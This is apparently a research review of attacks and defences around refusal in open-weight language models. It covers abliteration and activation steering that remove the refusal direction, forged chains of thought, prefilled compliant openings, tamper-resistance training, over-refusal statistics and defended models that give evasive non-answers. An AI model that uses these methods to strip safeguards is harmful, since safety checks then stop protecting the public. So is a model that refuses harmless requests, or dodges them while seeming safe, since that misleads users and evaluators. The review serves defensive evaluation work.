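These are strong results for so little training data. They may somewhat overstate the defence's strength, because an attacker trained by reinforcement learning learns very little when almost every attempt fails. Shah and colleagues also say that both methods may fail against attackers who can use the model's gradients. ACT lowered MMLU scores by 3 to 8 points, and on every model the drop was larger than with output-level training. MMLU contains few harmless questions that sound dangerous, so it is a poor test for needless refusals.

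Shah and colleagues also combined a jailbreak prompt with a forged chain of thought. They took compliant thinking from the undefended model, placed it in the defended model's thinking block, and let the defended model write the answer. All five ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while models with output-level training mostly complied. When the team also supplied the first sentence of a compliant answer on Qwen3 8B, the ACT model refused all 82 requests. A compliant chain of thought alone had led the distilled Llama, which had no such training, to answer 48% of requests.

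### Undoing and imitating the defence

An activation edit can still remove ACT's protection on at least some models. Shah and colleagues computed a direction d by averaging the difference between the ACT model's activations and the original model's at the shared tokens. If the defence is mainly a shift along d, adding d to the original model's activations should imitate it, and subtracting d from the ACT model's activations should undo it. The table gives refusal rates at the best strength tested for each model.

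| Model | Jailbreaks, original plus d | Jailbreaks, ACT minus d | Harmless requests, original plus d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 1% | 21% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 99% | 0% | 56% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 72% | 5% | 36% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 34% | 98% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 53% | – | – |

Without steering, the original Qwen3 8B refused 1% of the jailbreaks and the ACT model refused 96%. Adding d to the original and subtracting it from the ACT model almost exactly swapped these rates. On Qwen3 1.7B, steering also swapped the rates, but the original model with d added refused more than half of harmless requests. Removing the smaller model's defence was much easier than copying it. At half that strength, subtracting d from the ACT model had already cut refusal of jailbreaks to 2%, while adding d to the original had raised it only to 6%.

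This result replicated only partly in the other three models. Phi-4-reasoning gave many empty responses under steering, so its percentages are unreliable. On Gemma, adding d helped a little and subtracting it did nothing. On gpt-oss-20b, adding d produced some refusals, but the other two tests gave unusable output. Shah and colleagues suspect that they didn't find the right layers and strengths. Alternatively, the defence in these models may not be mainly a shift in one direction.

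The ACT model in the Qwen results withstands a jailbreak prompt but fails when someone also edits its activations, which seems to support the common claim about combined attacks. But the tests used only jailbreak prompts. Without the rate for plain harmful requests after subtracting d, we can't tell whether the edit makes the model vulnerable to jailbreaks again or removes refusal altogether.

### Whether thinking makes refusal more robust

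In the most direct test of what thinking does, Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each request with thinking on and 32 with it off, on four models. The majority outcome was the same either way for between 70% and 97% of requests. Thinking made Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Phi-4-reasoning comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, and made gpt-oss-20b refuse more of both. It didn't make any model better at telling the two apart. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason about safety rules, which may be why thinking made it refuse more, but ablation still cut its refusal rate from 93% to 7% or less.

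Thinking mostly changes where a model's safety fails. It makes the model more robust when an attack affects the answer but leaves a refusing chain of thought intact. An activation edit applied from the start also changes the chain of thought, and anyone who can write into the thinking block has a new way to attack. ACT blocked that attack, but it did so by strengthening refusal before the thinking begins.

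A model's thinking can also contain harmful content even when its final answer is a refusal. In one example from Yang, Meier and colleagues, the unsteered model went through several ways to break into an official's email account, then declined to help. Anyone running the model from its weights could have read all of that reasoning.

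## Training defences against activation edits and combined attacks

ACT trains a model to withstand adversarial prompts, but an activation edit undid that training on two Qwen models. Other defences train a model to withstand activation edits, and some make single edits much less effective, at least on some models. Of the defences below, only abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) was tested against an edit and a prefilled opening together, and the combined attack still worked on more than half of the requests.

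### Rehearsing the edit during training

The most direct approach is to edit the model's activations during training and teach it to stay safe anyway. Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) ablates the refusal direction in the last three quarters of the layers with probability 0.5. It recomputes the direction every four steps because the weights keep changing. DeepRefusal also ablates the direction at random during training. Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for a limited change to the activations, in any direction, that pushes the model towards a harmful answer, then trains the model to refuse despite it.

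ART, which Kuo and colleagues propose as an add-on to other safeguards, rehearses abliteration. It trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one harmful:

1. Compute a refusal direction at every layer.
2. Remove each direction from its own layer's weights, one layer at a time, and keep the edit that makes the harmful answers most probable.
3. Work out which weight changes would make those answers less probable in the edited model.
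4. Apply these changes to the unedited model, along with changes that keep the preferred answers probable.

If θ is the model's weights and θ′ the weights after the simulated edit, each update is

θ ← θ − η[∇L_edit(θ′) + 2∇L_keep(θ)]

Here η is the step size. L_edit falls as harmful answers become less probable in the edited model, and L_keep falls as preferred answers become more probable in the unedited one. TAR uses the same shortcut. ART takes little compute. It runs for 200 steps on the smallest model and chooses a new layer every 10 steps.

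L_edit rewards the edited model for any output other than the harmful answer, whether that is a refusal or something evasive or muddled. A low ASR after ART therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the edited model refuses.

### ART against abliteration and prefilling together

Kuo and colleagues tested ART on Gemma 3 1B with BeaverTails requests. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) without ART and then with it. For the abliteration attack, a request again counts as answered if any of the edits worked.

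| Existing safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% → 0% | 20% → 5% | 93% → 49% | 96% → 67% |
| SEAM | 7% → 0% | 16% → 2% | 80% → 64% | 76% → 68% |
| TAR | 5% → 0% | 4% → 1% | 76% → 55% | 66% → 56% |

ART lowered every rate, but it took only about half to two thirds as many points off the combined attack as off abliteration alone. If each rate comes from about 100 requests, the 29-point drop on the model without a safeguard is well outside the margin of error. The drops of 8 and 10 points with SEAM and TAR are not. (The paper's abstract puts ART's reductions at 10% to 20%, while those in the table run from 3 to 44 points.)

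Adding the prefilled opening to abliteration gained 3 points before ART and 18 after it, on the model without a safeguard. Prefilling may well exploit a gap that ART leaves open, since ART rehearses only the edit. But the two gains are hard to compare, because abliteration had left only 7 points to gain before ART. After ART the interaction is +13 points with a margin of about 14, so it could be zero. In log-odds, whether the attacks interact depends on the no-attack rate, which the test measured as 0%. Adding log-odds predicts 91% for the pair if the true no-attack rate is 0.5%, and 62% if it is 3%, compared with the observed 67%.

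Adding ART to the model without a safeguard also raised its refusals of ordinary harmless instructions from none to 11%. Kuo and colleagues call the loss of usefulness modest, but few people would keep using an assistant that refused one harmless instruction in nine. When ART was added to the model with TAR, this refusal rate fell from 13.5% to 5%, so the effect depends on which safeguard, if any, the model already has.

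On Llama 3.1 8B, ART alone cut the success rate of abliteration by 34 percentage points but did not make harmful fine-tuning less successful. Adding ART to TAR brought the success rate to 67% for abliteration and 43% for harmful fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues tested these attacks separately and did not report results for the combined attack on an 8-billion-parameter model with ART.

### Spreading refusal over more directions

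Ablating one direction works best when that direction accounts for most of the difference between refusing and complying. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) attributes this concentration to the training data, in which many refusals begin with the same words.

Suppose a model is learning to open a refusal with the token r. The gradient of the loss with respect to the final-layer activation h is

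g = Wp − w_r

where p is the model's current probabilities for the next token, W holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary, and w_r is the vector for r. Training pushes h in the opposite direction from g, which is towards w_r. If every refusal in the data opens with "I", every example pushes towards the same vector. If the openings vary, the pushes point in different directions.

Labunets measures how spread out they are with the stable rank. This is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest one, and it roughly counts the directions that share the variation. For a table of opening tokens it reduces to

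stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals with the most common opening token)

Eighty refusals that all open with "I" have a stable rank of 1, while a set with sixteen equally common openings has a stable rank of 16. If half the refusals open with "I", the stable rank is 2, however varied the other half is. Adding a few unusual refusals to a repetitive dataset should therefore do little to raise the stable rank.

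All of Labunets's experiments used OLMo 2 1B. One simulated a single small training step on each harmful prompt and compared the resulting changes in activation with the model's existing refusal direction. Steps towards a refusal and steps towards an answer moved the average activation in opposite directions along roughly the same axis. The changes were also concentrated in a few directions, with stable ranks of about 1 to 3 across 60 prompts. This supports the idea that training on opening tokens helps create the refusal direction. The match was only partial, however, as the main axis of change had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction.

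The most useful test for a developer involved fine-tuning. Labunets took 40 harmless chemistry questions that the model normally answers and trained separate copies to refuse them with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening tokens. Using harmless questions made sense because the model had no earlier refusals of them to confuse the result. Training stopped once a copy refused at least 60% of the questions, so all the copies started from a similar refusal rate. Copies with more varied openings had a higher stable rank in their middle and late layers, and ablating one direction removed less of their refusal.

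This defence would be easy to apply if it holds up, since it needs only a different set of example answers. The evidence is still limited. With 40 questions, one changed answer moves the refusal rate by 2.5 points. The copies also needed different numbers of training steps, and the effect of ablation rose and fell sharply during training in the two copies that Labunets tracked. An attacker's obvious response is to ablate several directions, as Piras and colleagues did, but Labunets did not test this. There is also little reason to expect varied openings to stop prefilling, which replaces whatever opening the model would have written. Labunets considers varied openings unlikely to be a complete defence by themselves.

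Extended-Refusal, another defence in this family, spreads refusal over more token positions in the answer. Its developers also tested it only against ordinary ablation.

### Making the direction hard to estimate

An attacker has to find the refusal direction before removing it, and two recent defences interfere with this search by planting false signals. Abliteration mitigation via refusal aliases (AMRA) remaps refusal activations to random substitutes and adjusts the parts of the model that use them. Decoy direction optimisation adds a strong false signal so that the attacker removes the decoy and leaves refusal in place.

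INSEP, by Brugere and colleagues, weakens the real signal instead. It trains the model so that harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the direction that the attacker estimates. Its measure of separability at each layer is

d = (mean on harmful prompts − mean on harmless prompts)² / (sum of the two variances)

where the means and variances are those of the activations' components along the estimated direction. In the earlier toy model, the harmful and harmless averages had components of 6.4 and 1.4. If each group has a variance of 1, d is 5² / 2 = 12.5. Bringing the averages to within 0.5 of each other would cut d to 0.125. Shrinking all the activations would not change d at all, which closes off an easy way for the model to cheat.

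One training step goes like this:

1. Draw 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts.
2. Pick the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart, to imitate an attacker with well-chosen prompts.
3. Estimate the refusal direction from those prompts at every layer and find the layer with the largest d.
4. Adjust a small set of added weights to reduce d there.
5. In the same adjustment, train the model to keep its original refusals, to keep its original answers to harmless prompts, and to refuse even after a prefilled compliant opening.

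The fifth step is meant to stop the model from reducing d by losing the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, and it seems to have worked on Llama 3.2 1B. The component along the estimated direction ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 99.7% of the time before training and 48.8% of the time afterwards, which is about chance. But a better linear classifier, which also accounts for how the activations vary, still separated the two groups almost perfectly after training.

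Brugere and colleagues also removed that classifier's direction, which looks like an obvious second target. This raised the original model's harm score, which runs from 0 to 1, to 0.40, while the INSEP model scored 0.04. A direction can evidently separate harmful from harmless prompts without determining whether the model refuses. This one separated them at the original model's first layer, before much processing had happened. The INSEP model must therefore refuse through some other mechanism, which the study did not identify.

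The separability term accounts for only part of the improvement. On Qwen2.5 7B, Brugere and colleagues trained a version that dropped the term and used randomly chosen prompts, leaving only the behavioural training in step 5. On their overall score, explained below, that version reached 0.69, compared with 0.47 for the undefended model and 0.88 for full INSEP. More than half of the gain therefore came from fairly ordinary training on refusals, harmless answers and prefilled openings. The separability term mattered most against directional ablation, where the harm score was 0.43 without it and 0.05 with it.

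### A score that exposes broken models

Because harm classifiers score gibberish as safe, Brugere and colleagues rank defences by a composite:

composite = (1 − average harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − false refusals) × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU)

Coherence is the share of responses that are well formed, and directness is the share that address the question. Taking the minimum prevents a high mark on one measure from making up for a low mark on another.

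These are the results on Qwen2.5 7B. The five attack columns give harm scores, so lower is better. "Affine" moves the activation's component along the refusal direction towards its average on harmless prompts instead of towards zero. "Multiple" removes several directions using Piras and colleagues' method, and "search" is an automated search for the best edit. "Quality" is the lowest of the three behavioural measures.

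| Defence | Composite | Ablation | Affine | Multiple | Search | Prefilling | Quality | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.864 | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.076 | 0.171 | 0.022 | 0.936 | 78.3% |
| ART | 0.607 | 0.160 | 0.374 | 0.321 | 0.598 | 0.302 | 0.942 | 77.7% |
| Booster | 0.551 | 0.432 | 0.171 | 0.335 | 0.770 | 0.200 | 0.949 | 73.5% |
| LAT | 0.517 | 0.608 | 0.109 | 0.192 | 0.862 | 0.002 | 0.833 | 77.5% |
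| None | 0.471 | 0.801 | 0.576 | 0.197 | 0.847 | 0.101 | 0.949 | 78.2% |
| Circuit breaking | 0.459 | 0.797 | 0.582 | 0.198 | 0.909 | 0.098 | 0.950 | 78.5% |
| AMRA | 0.416 | 0.041 | 0.046 | 0.064 | 0.048 | 0.117 | 0.527 | 66.3% |
| ReFAT | 0.291 | 0.734 | 0.769 | 0.604 | 0.847 | 0.528 | 0.961 | 78.2% |

(Booster is a safeguard against harmful fine-tuning.) AMRA would rank first on harm alone, with an average of 0.063 against INSEP's 0.075. But nearly half of its responses failed to address the question, and it lost 12 points on MMLU. The composite counts these losses as well as harm, so AMRA scores 0.937 × 0.527 × 0.848, or about 0.42, which is below the score for no defence.

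The full grid covers seven defences, five attacks and eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. INSEP averaged 0.80 across the models, followed by circuit breaking and ART at 0.56, while the undefended models averaged 0.47. Some of the low harm scores are false successes. LAT reduced Llama 3.2 1B's average harm to 0.003 by making it refuse about 87% of harmless prompts, and AMRA reduced Gemma 2 2B's to 0.007, but only 17% of that model's responses addressed the question.

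ART also led to evasive answers in this test. On 163 of 500 harmful prompts, the ART version of Llama 3.2 1B neither refused nor helped, and typically replied that it didn't understand. To check whether these replies could lead to harmful answers, Brugere and colleagues either asked the model to continue or repeated the request. None of the 163 follow-ups produced a harmful answer, but 159 repeated the same evasion word for word, so the model was safe on these prompts because it wasn't working properly.

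INSEP's lead is large, but the comparison probably overstates it. ReFAT, ART and AMRA had no public code, so Brugere and colleagues rebuilt them from their papers. They trained ART through a small set of added weights, but its published learning rate was meant for training the whole model, and they acknowledge that it is too low for their set-up. They raised the rate on two models and kept it on the other six. On Phi-4, the resulting ART model had a harm score of 0.60 under the affine edit, compared with 0.10 for the undefended model. Poor reconstruction is at least as likely to explain this as a poor method. The same doubt applies to ReFAT, whose average harm across the grid was higher than with no defence.

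Tuning can change the scores a lot. After 100 trials per method on Qwen2.5 7B, circuit breaking's best composite rose from 0.46 to 0.76, still short of INSEP's untuned 0.86. The tuned version's harm scores were 0.03 or less under four of the attacks but 0.82 under plain ablation. Averaging across attacks obscures this weakness, which an attacker could exploit simply by choosing ablation. Brugere and colleagues therefore also report a composite based on the worst attack for each defence. INSEP averages 0.74 on this measure, and ART, the runner-up, averages 0.40.

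### Attacks outside the INSEP grid

None of the INSEP experiments, including those in the appendix, combines attacks. The attack tables also omit harm scores for defended models without an attack, so two of the four conditions needed to measure an interaction are missing (no attack and both attacks together). INSEP trains against prefilling and direction-based edits separately, which is a reasonable start but doesn't show that the model would refuse when someone applies both. LAT's harm scores on Qwen2.5 7B differ widely between the two kinds of attack, at 0.002 under prefilling and 0.862 under the automated search for edits.

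Brugere and colleagues also did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model, which is probably the most important gap. INSEP disrupts the averaging method, but Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal directions by gradient descent, without relying on averages. If the INSEP model still refuses by some linear route, that kind of search might find it. The grid hints at this possibility, since the attack that removes multiple directions was the strongest against INSEP on four of the eight models.

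Training on more token positions also strengthens the defence. INSEP normally trains on activations at the last token of the prompt. When attackers could choose among the last five positions on Llama 3.2 1B, this version had a worst-case harm score of 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the undefended model. Training INSEP on all five positions lowered the score to 0.13, but took 500 training steps instead of 150.

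Changing the attacker's prompts helped much less. Most of the tests used harmful and harmless prompts similar to INSEP's training data, which could have made the defence look better than it is. When the direction was estimated from a separate collection of prompts on Llama 3.2 1B, it recovered some of its ability to separate harmful from harmless prompts, but ablating it gave a harm score of only 0.03, compared with 0.49 for the undefended model under the same attack.

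INSEP does not protect against harmful fine-tuning. After 100 steps of it, Llama 3.2 1B had a harm score of 0.72 with INSEP and 0.73 with no defence. None of the other defences did noticeably better. Brugere and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a separate threat and leave it out of the grid, which is fair for comparing defences against abliteration, but someone who has the weights can use either attack.

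### Ordinary post-training and steering

Certain kinds of safety fine-tuning might make refusal more resistant to attack even without a special defence. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways. The first was plain supervised fine-tuning, the second added written reasoning about whether the request was safe, and the third was odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), a relative of DPO that doesn't need a frozen reference model.

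The table shows the ASR on 2,000 jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, followed by the share of 250 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that each model refused.

| Model | Supervised | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48%, 60% | 45%, 43% | 22%, 34% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44%, 36% | 39%, 1% | 3%, 32% |
| Qwen3 8B | 35%, 62% | 37%, 24% | 19%, 32% |

The ORPO version of each of the three models resisted jailbreak prompts best, but it isn't clear that the method caused this. The two supervised versions trained on 16,000 harmless instructions and 4,000 safety examples, while ORPO trained on 11,179 prompts that appear to be all safety examples. Nguyen and colleagues describe the data as matched, but a model trained almost entirely on safety examples should become more cautious under any method.

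Two of their experiments amount to a combined attack, because they steer a model away from refusal while giving it 250 of the jailbreak prompts. The steering was meant to reduce needless refusals. On Gemma with ORPO, the strongest setting cut these from 32% to 20%, and jailbreak success rose from 3.2% to 4.0%. On Qwen with supervised fine-tuning, needless refusals fell from 64% to 44%, and jailbreak success rose from 31.2% to 39.6%.

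The threshold model gives reason for caution about concluding that ORPO makes refusal withstand steering. The rise on Qwen corresponds to lowering every score by about 0.23 standard deviations. The same shift on Gemma would have raised the ASR from 3.2% to only 5.2%, which is too close to the observed 4.0% to tell apart with 250 prompts, so Gemma may simply have started further from the cut-off. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't run plain harmful requests under steering, so the results can't show an interaction. Whatever the reason, a model that starts at 3% and stays near 4% is still in a much better position than one that reaches 40%.

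Most of their other steering experiments pushed the models towards refusal, as a possible defence against jailbreak prompts. The results depended heavily on the model and the layer. On Gemma trained with reasoning, steering at the layers where the refusal direction was strongest cut jailbreak success from 36% to 17% without hurting MMLU scores. Steering at the later layers that had the most direct effect on refusal cut it only from 38% to 33%. On Qwen with supervised fine-tuning, steering where the refusal direction was strongest cut jailbreak success from 33% to 6%, but MMLU accuracy fell from 59% to 30%. Steering at the later layers cut jailbreak success to 20% without changing MMLU accuracy. Llama fared worst, with its accuracy falling to zero at a moderate steering strength after either supervised fine-tuning or ORPO.

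Nguyen and colleagues conclude that safety training faces a trilemma, because none of their methods produced refusal that was spread over many components, separate from general ability, and easy to correct with a small edit. But nine models that each lack at least one of these properties don't show that the properties conflict, especially since each model had only one training run. The first and last properties are in some tension, because if a small edit can easily correct refusal, a small edit can probably remove it too.

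Preference training may help against adversarial prompts without helping against activation edits. Labunets tested released checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B from successive training stages on 60 harmful requests. The supervised checkpoint refused nearly all of them, as did the later checkpoints trained with DPO and reinforcement learning. Ablating the refusal direction removed much less refusal from the supervised checkpoint than from the later ones, even though the direction had hardly changed. Two checkpoints can therefore refuse almost equally well before an edit and respond very differently to it. The comparison can't establish that preference training caused the weakness, because the stages differ in their data as well as their methods.

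## What the evidence means for safety claims about open-weight models

Two models can refuse equally well on release and behave very differently once someone edits them. The refusal rate of a released model is therefore a poor guide to what a person who downloads it could do. That person can try many attacks and keep the best one. Write A for the set of attacks within the person's means, and harm(a) for the share of harmful requests that get a coherent, harmful answer under attack a. The number that matters is then

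worst case = max harm(a), over every attack a in A

The answers have to be coherent because an edit that makes a model produce gibberish is no use to an attacker. Developers can test only some of the attacks in A, so apart from measurement error, the highest rate they find in any tampering test is a lower bound on the true worst case.

Kuo and colleagues found that adding a prefilled opening to abliteration sometimes lowered its success rate, so a single attack may be the worst case.

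### Counting the combinations

Earlier experiments supply realistic numbers for a small count. Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of abliteration on their 8B models, with three strengths at each of 32 layers. Struppek and colleagues used 115 prefilled openings, and Kirch and colleagues used 35 jailbreak methods. Testing these one at a time, plus the model with no attack, takes

1 + 96 + 115 + 35 = 247 conditions

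If the attacker can use one version from each group, or none, and combine them freely, the count is

(1 + 96) × (1 + 115) × (1 + 35) = 405,072 conditions

Testing 100 requests per condition means generating and judging about 40 million answers. If the attacker can edit two layers at once, the number of conditions rises to about 19 million.

A large company could afford to test 40 million answers, but those tests still wouldn't cover every possible attack. The strength of an activation edit can take any value, and fine-tuning can vary in data, learning rate and number of steps. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that there are vastly more possible 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*,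 consider exhaustive tampering tests computationally prohibitive and add that researchers don't yet have a general understanding of which tests are necessary and which are redundant.

Many tests are probably redundant. Che and colleagues ran five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, all trained to forget hazardous biology. Three patterns explained 89% of the variation in how well the attacks worked. A developer could therefore tune each type of attack separately, keep its three best settings, and test those in every combination, including combinations that leave out some types. For three types of attack, this takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 conditions.

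The shortcut can miss a setting that is weak alone but strong in combination. Che and colleagues ran their attacks separately and on one model family, so we can't tell from their result how often that happens. Outside testers who choose their own methods are a useful check.

### Refusal by default and after modification

Developers can make three claims about a released model, each of which needs its own evidence: that it refuses harmful requests by default, that its refusal survives certain modifications, and that it lacks the dangerous capability.

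To show that a model refuses by default, a developer needs to test it on plain harmful requests, using the settings ordinary users will have and several samples per request. The developer also needs to test harmless requests to check for needless refusals. The number of requests limits how strong the claim can be. If none of 100 requests gets a harmful answer, the true rate could still be about 3%. Default refusal is worth having because many people use a model as it comes, but it isn't evidence that the model will still refuse after someone tries to remove that behavior.

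Anyone who claims that refusal survives modification has to name the modifications, and should also give the number of attempts, the data and computing power available to the attacker, and whether the attacker knew about the defence. Without these details, readers can't tell which attacks a "tamper-resistant" model withstands. For example, TAR and SEAM were each built to withstand fine-tuning, which abliteration doesn't require.

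A developer's own test of a defence is weaker evidence than an attack by someone who wants the defence to fail. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while the best defences last only several hundred training steps when other teams test them. The gap is smaller than it looks, because one step can cover many examples.

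### Showing that a capability is missing

Refusal doesn't matter if a model can't do something dangerous, but a model can appear to lack knowledge it still has. Che and colleagues tested eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. They measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gives about 25%. These are the results for four of the methods, with a conversation score out of 10 as a measure of fluency.

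| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Fine-tuning restored most of the circuit-breaking model's biology knowledge within 16 steps, using at most 128 examples. Someone who tested the model only with prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points. The examples were text from biology papers, but one step is very unlikely to teach a model that much biology, so the knowledge must have been there already. TAR resisted fine-tuning much better, but the model it produced could barely hold a conversation.

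The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. When the UK AI Security Institute tried a private prompt attack that most of the team had never seen, fine-tuning still matched or beat it on 60 models. Tampering tests can therefore be useful for hosted models too, because they give a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might do. Results on other model families could differ.

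OpenAI ran a much more expensive test before releasing gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The OpenAI team played this attacker in two stages:

1. They used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while scores on a science benchmark held up.
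2. They trained the model further in biology, with a web browser, and in cybersecurity, with a command line and 264 hacking puzzles.

The first stage avoids most of the problem of counting combinations, because once a model refuses almost nothing, a jailbreak prompt or activation edit has little refusal left to remove. The remaining question is how capable the model is.

On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the training, it outperformed human experts, whose baseline was about 20%. Treating the zero as a measure of knowledge would therefore have badly underestimated what the model knew. The model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

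Training made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model never refused those tasks, so training had no refusals to remove. No version completed the simulated network attacks without hints. On nearly all of OpenAI's tests, the trained models scored below o3, which the company had already rated below its "High" risk threshold. For biology, that threshold means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI concluded that even after this training, gpt-oss-120b did not reach the "High" threshold in either field.

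This is much better evidence for a missing capability than any refusal rate, but it gives only a lower bound on what the model could do, because the team used fairly simple tools, had limited training data and did not restore the documents OpenAI had filtered out. The conclusion also reflects the methods available in August 2025. Training methods and tools have improved since then, and OpenAI can't recall the weights.

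Not every developer could reach the same conclusion now. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with 320 billion parameters, in August 2026. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. A claim that the strongest open models lack dangerous cyber skills would be false.

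### What filtering can and can't remove

Leaving hazardous material out of the pretraining data is the most direct way to keep a model from learning a dangerous capability. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted far more fine-tuning than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute, though it also removed many harmless documents.

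Filtering had no visible effect on gpt-oss. OpenAI reused its filters for hazardous material and also roughly halved several biology-related datasets. It then trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, for which those datasets had not been cut, to stop refusing, and found them about equally good at biology. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways. Halving a dataset is also very different from removing every flagged document, since a fact that appears in a hundred papers will still be in the data after fifty are removed. OpenAI sees a possible upside in the result, because attackers may also gain little by training the model on more biology.

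Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering works better for whole fields of science or engineering than for narrow topics or for tendencies such as toxicity and refusal. Cybersecurity is especially awkward to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

A model trained on filtered data can still use a hazardous document that someone gives it. It might be worse than an expert model at finding the right document, just as untrained people are worse at this than experts, but Casper and colleagues know of no test of this on large models. A safety claim based on filtering should therefore state whether testers gave the model a search tool or relevant papers.

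### What developers report and what rules require

Few developers publish tampering tests. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models released between January and October 2025, each from a different organisation. Six developers mentioned choosing or filtering data for safety. Only the developer of gpt-oss reported tampering tests, and none mentioned training against tampering. Others may have run tests without reporting them, but outsiders can't rely on unpublished results.

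Even the gpt-oss tests don't show how refusal holds up under activation edits or combined attacks. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, with brief trials of supervised fine-tuning and other methods. Those methods were reasonable for a claim about capability, and OpenAI didn't claim that refusal would survive.

Z.ai took a different precaution with GLM-5.3. It published the model's scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks but held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A delay gives a developer time to find problems and act on them before release, but it doesn't restrict anyone afterward. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks but did not work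 on safeguarded Claude models. The team works for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so independent tests of the safeguards would be welcome.

Shared tests would make such results easier to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) collects fine-tuning attacks, other forms of tampering, and defences in one framework, and measures both harmful answers and general ability.

US rules leave all this to the developer. According to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework in August 2026 under which the main AI developers have new models checked for safety before release. The framework doesn't cover open-source models, and no federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out adversarial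 testing, though this could still mean testing with prompts alone. The Act's exemptions for open-source models don't apply to those with systemic risk.

### Modified models in circulation

Most people who want a model without refusals don't need to edit one themselves. The US radio station WYSU (2026) reported that Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. It also reported that these now outnumber models whose safeguards people have removed by other methods. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that ...*, gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July 2026, which includes models tagged "uncensored" or "heretic". (Heretic is a tool for removing refusal.)

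The two figures cover different labels, so they can't be compared to work out monthly growth. They also count listings, and one model can have several, for instance for compressed versions. Neither figure measures how many people use the models or what they use them for.

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. An abliterated model isn't necessarily designed for any of these, so the policy is hard to apply. In early October the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that other models with similar marketing remained, including another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same person, who claims it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

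Running GLM-5.3 privately is difficult because its 320 billion parameters take up about 640 gigabytes in a common 16-bit format. The startup Abliteration AI has removed that obstacle by editing the model, keeping the edited weights on its own machines and selling access over the internet, as described in famesystems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). The company markets the service for security testing and other tasks that mainstream models decline. 商傳媒 reports that the service still won't produce text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm. A hosted service can monitor its customers and cut them off, which nobody can do to people running a downloaded copy.

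### How much risk the edits add

Fine-tuning could already remove refusal before abliteration was developed. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Abliteration is easier because it needs no harmful example answers and no training. Kuo and colleagues computed their directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. But the saving is modest for someone who already knows how to fine-tune a model.

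People without those skills save much more effort, because they can now use an edited model that somebody else made. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves but distinguishes this from distributing such models to everyone. The distinction seems right, because one competent person can do the work once for thousands of others, so the average user's lack of skill offers little protection.

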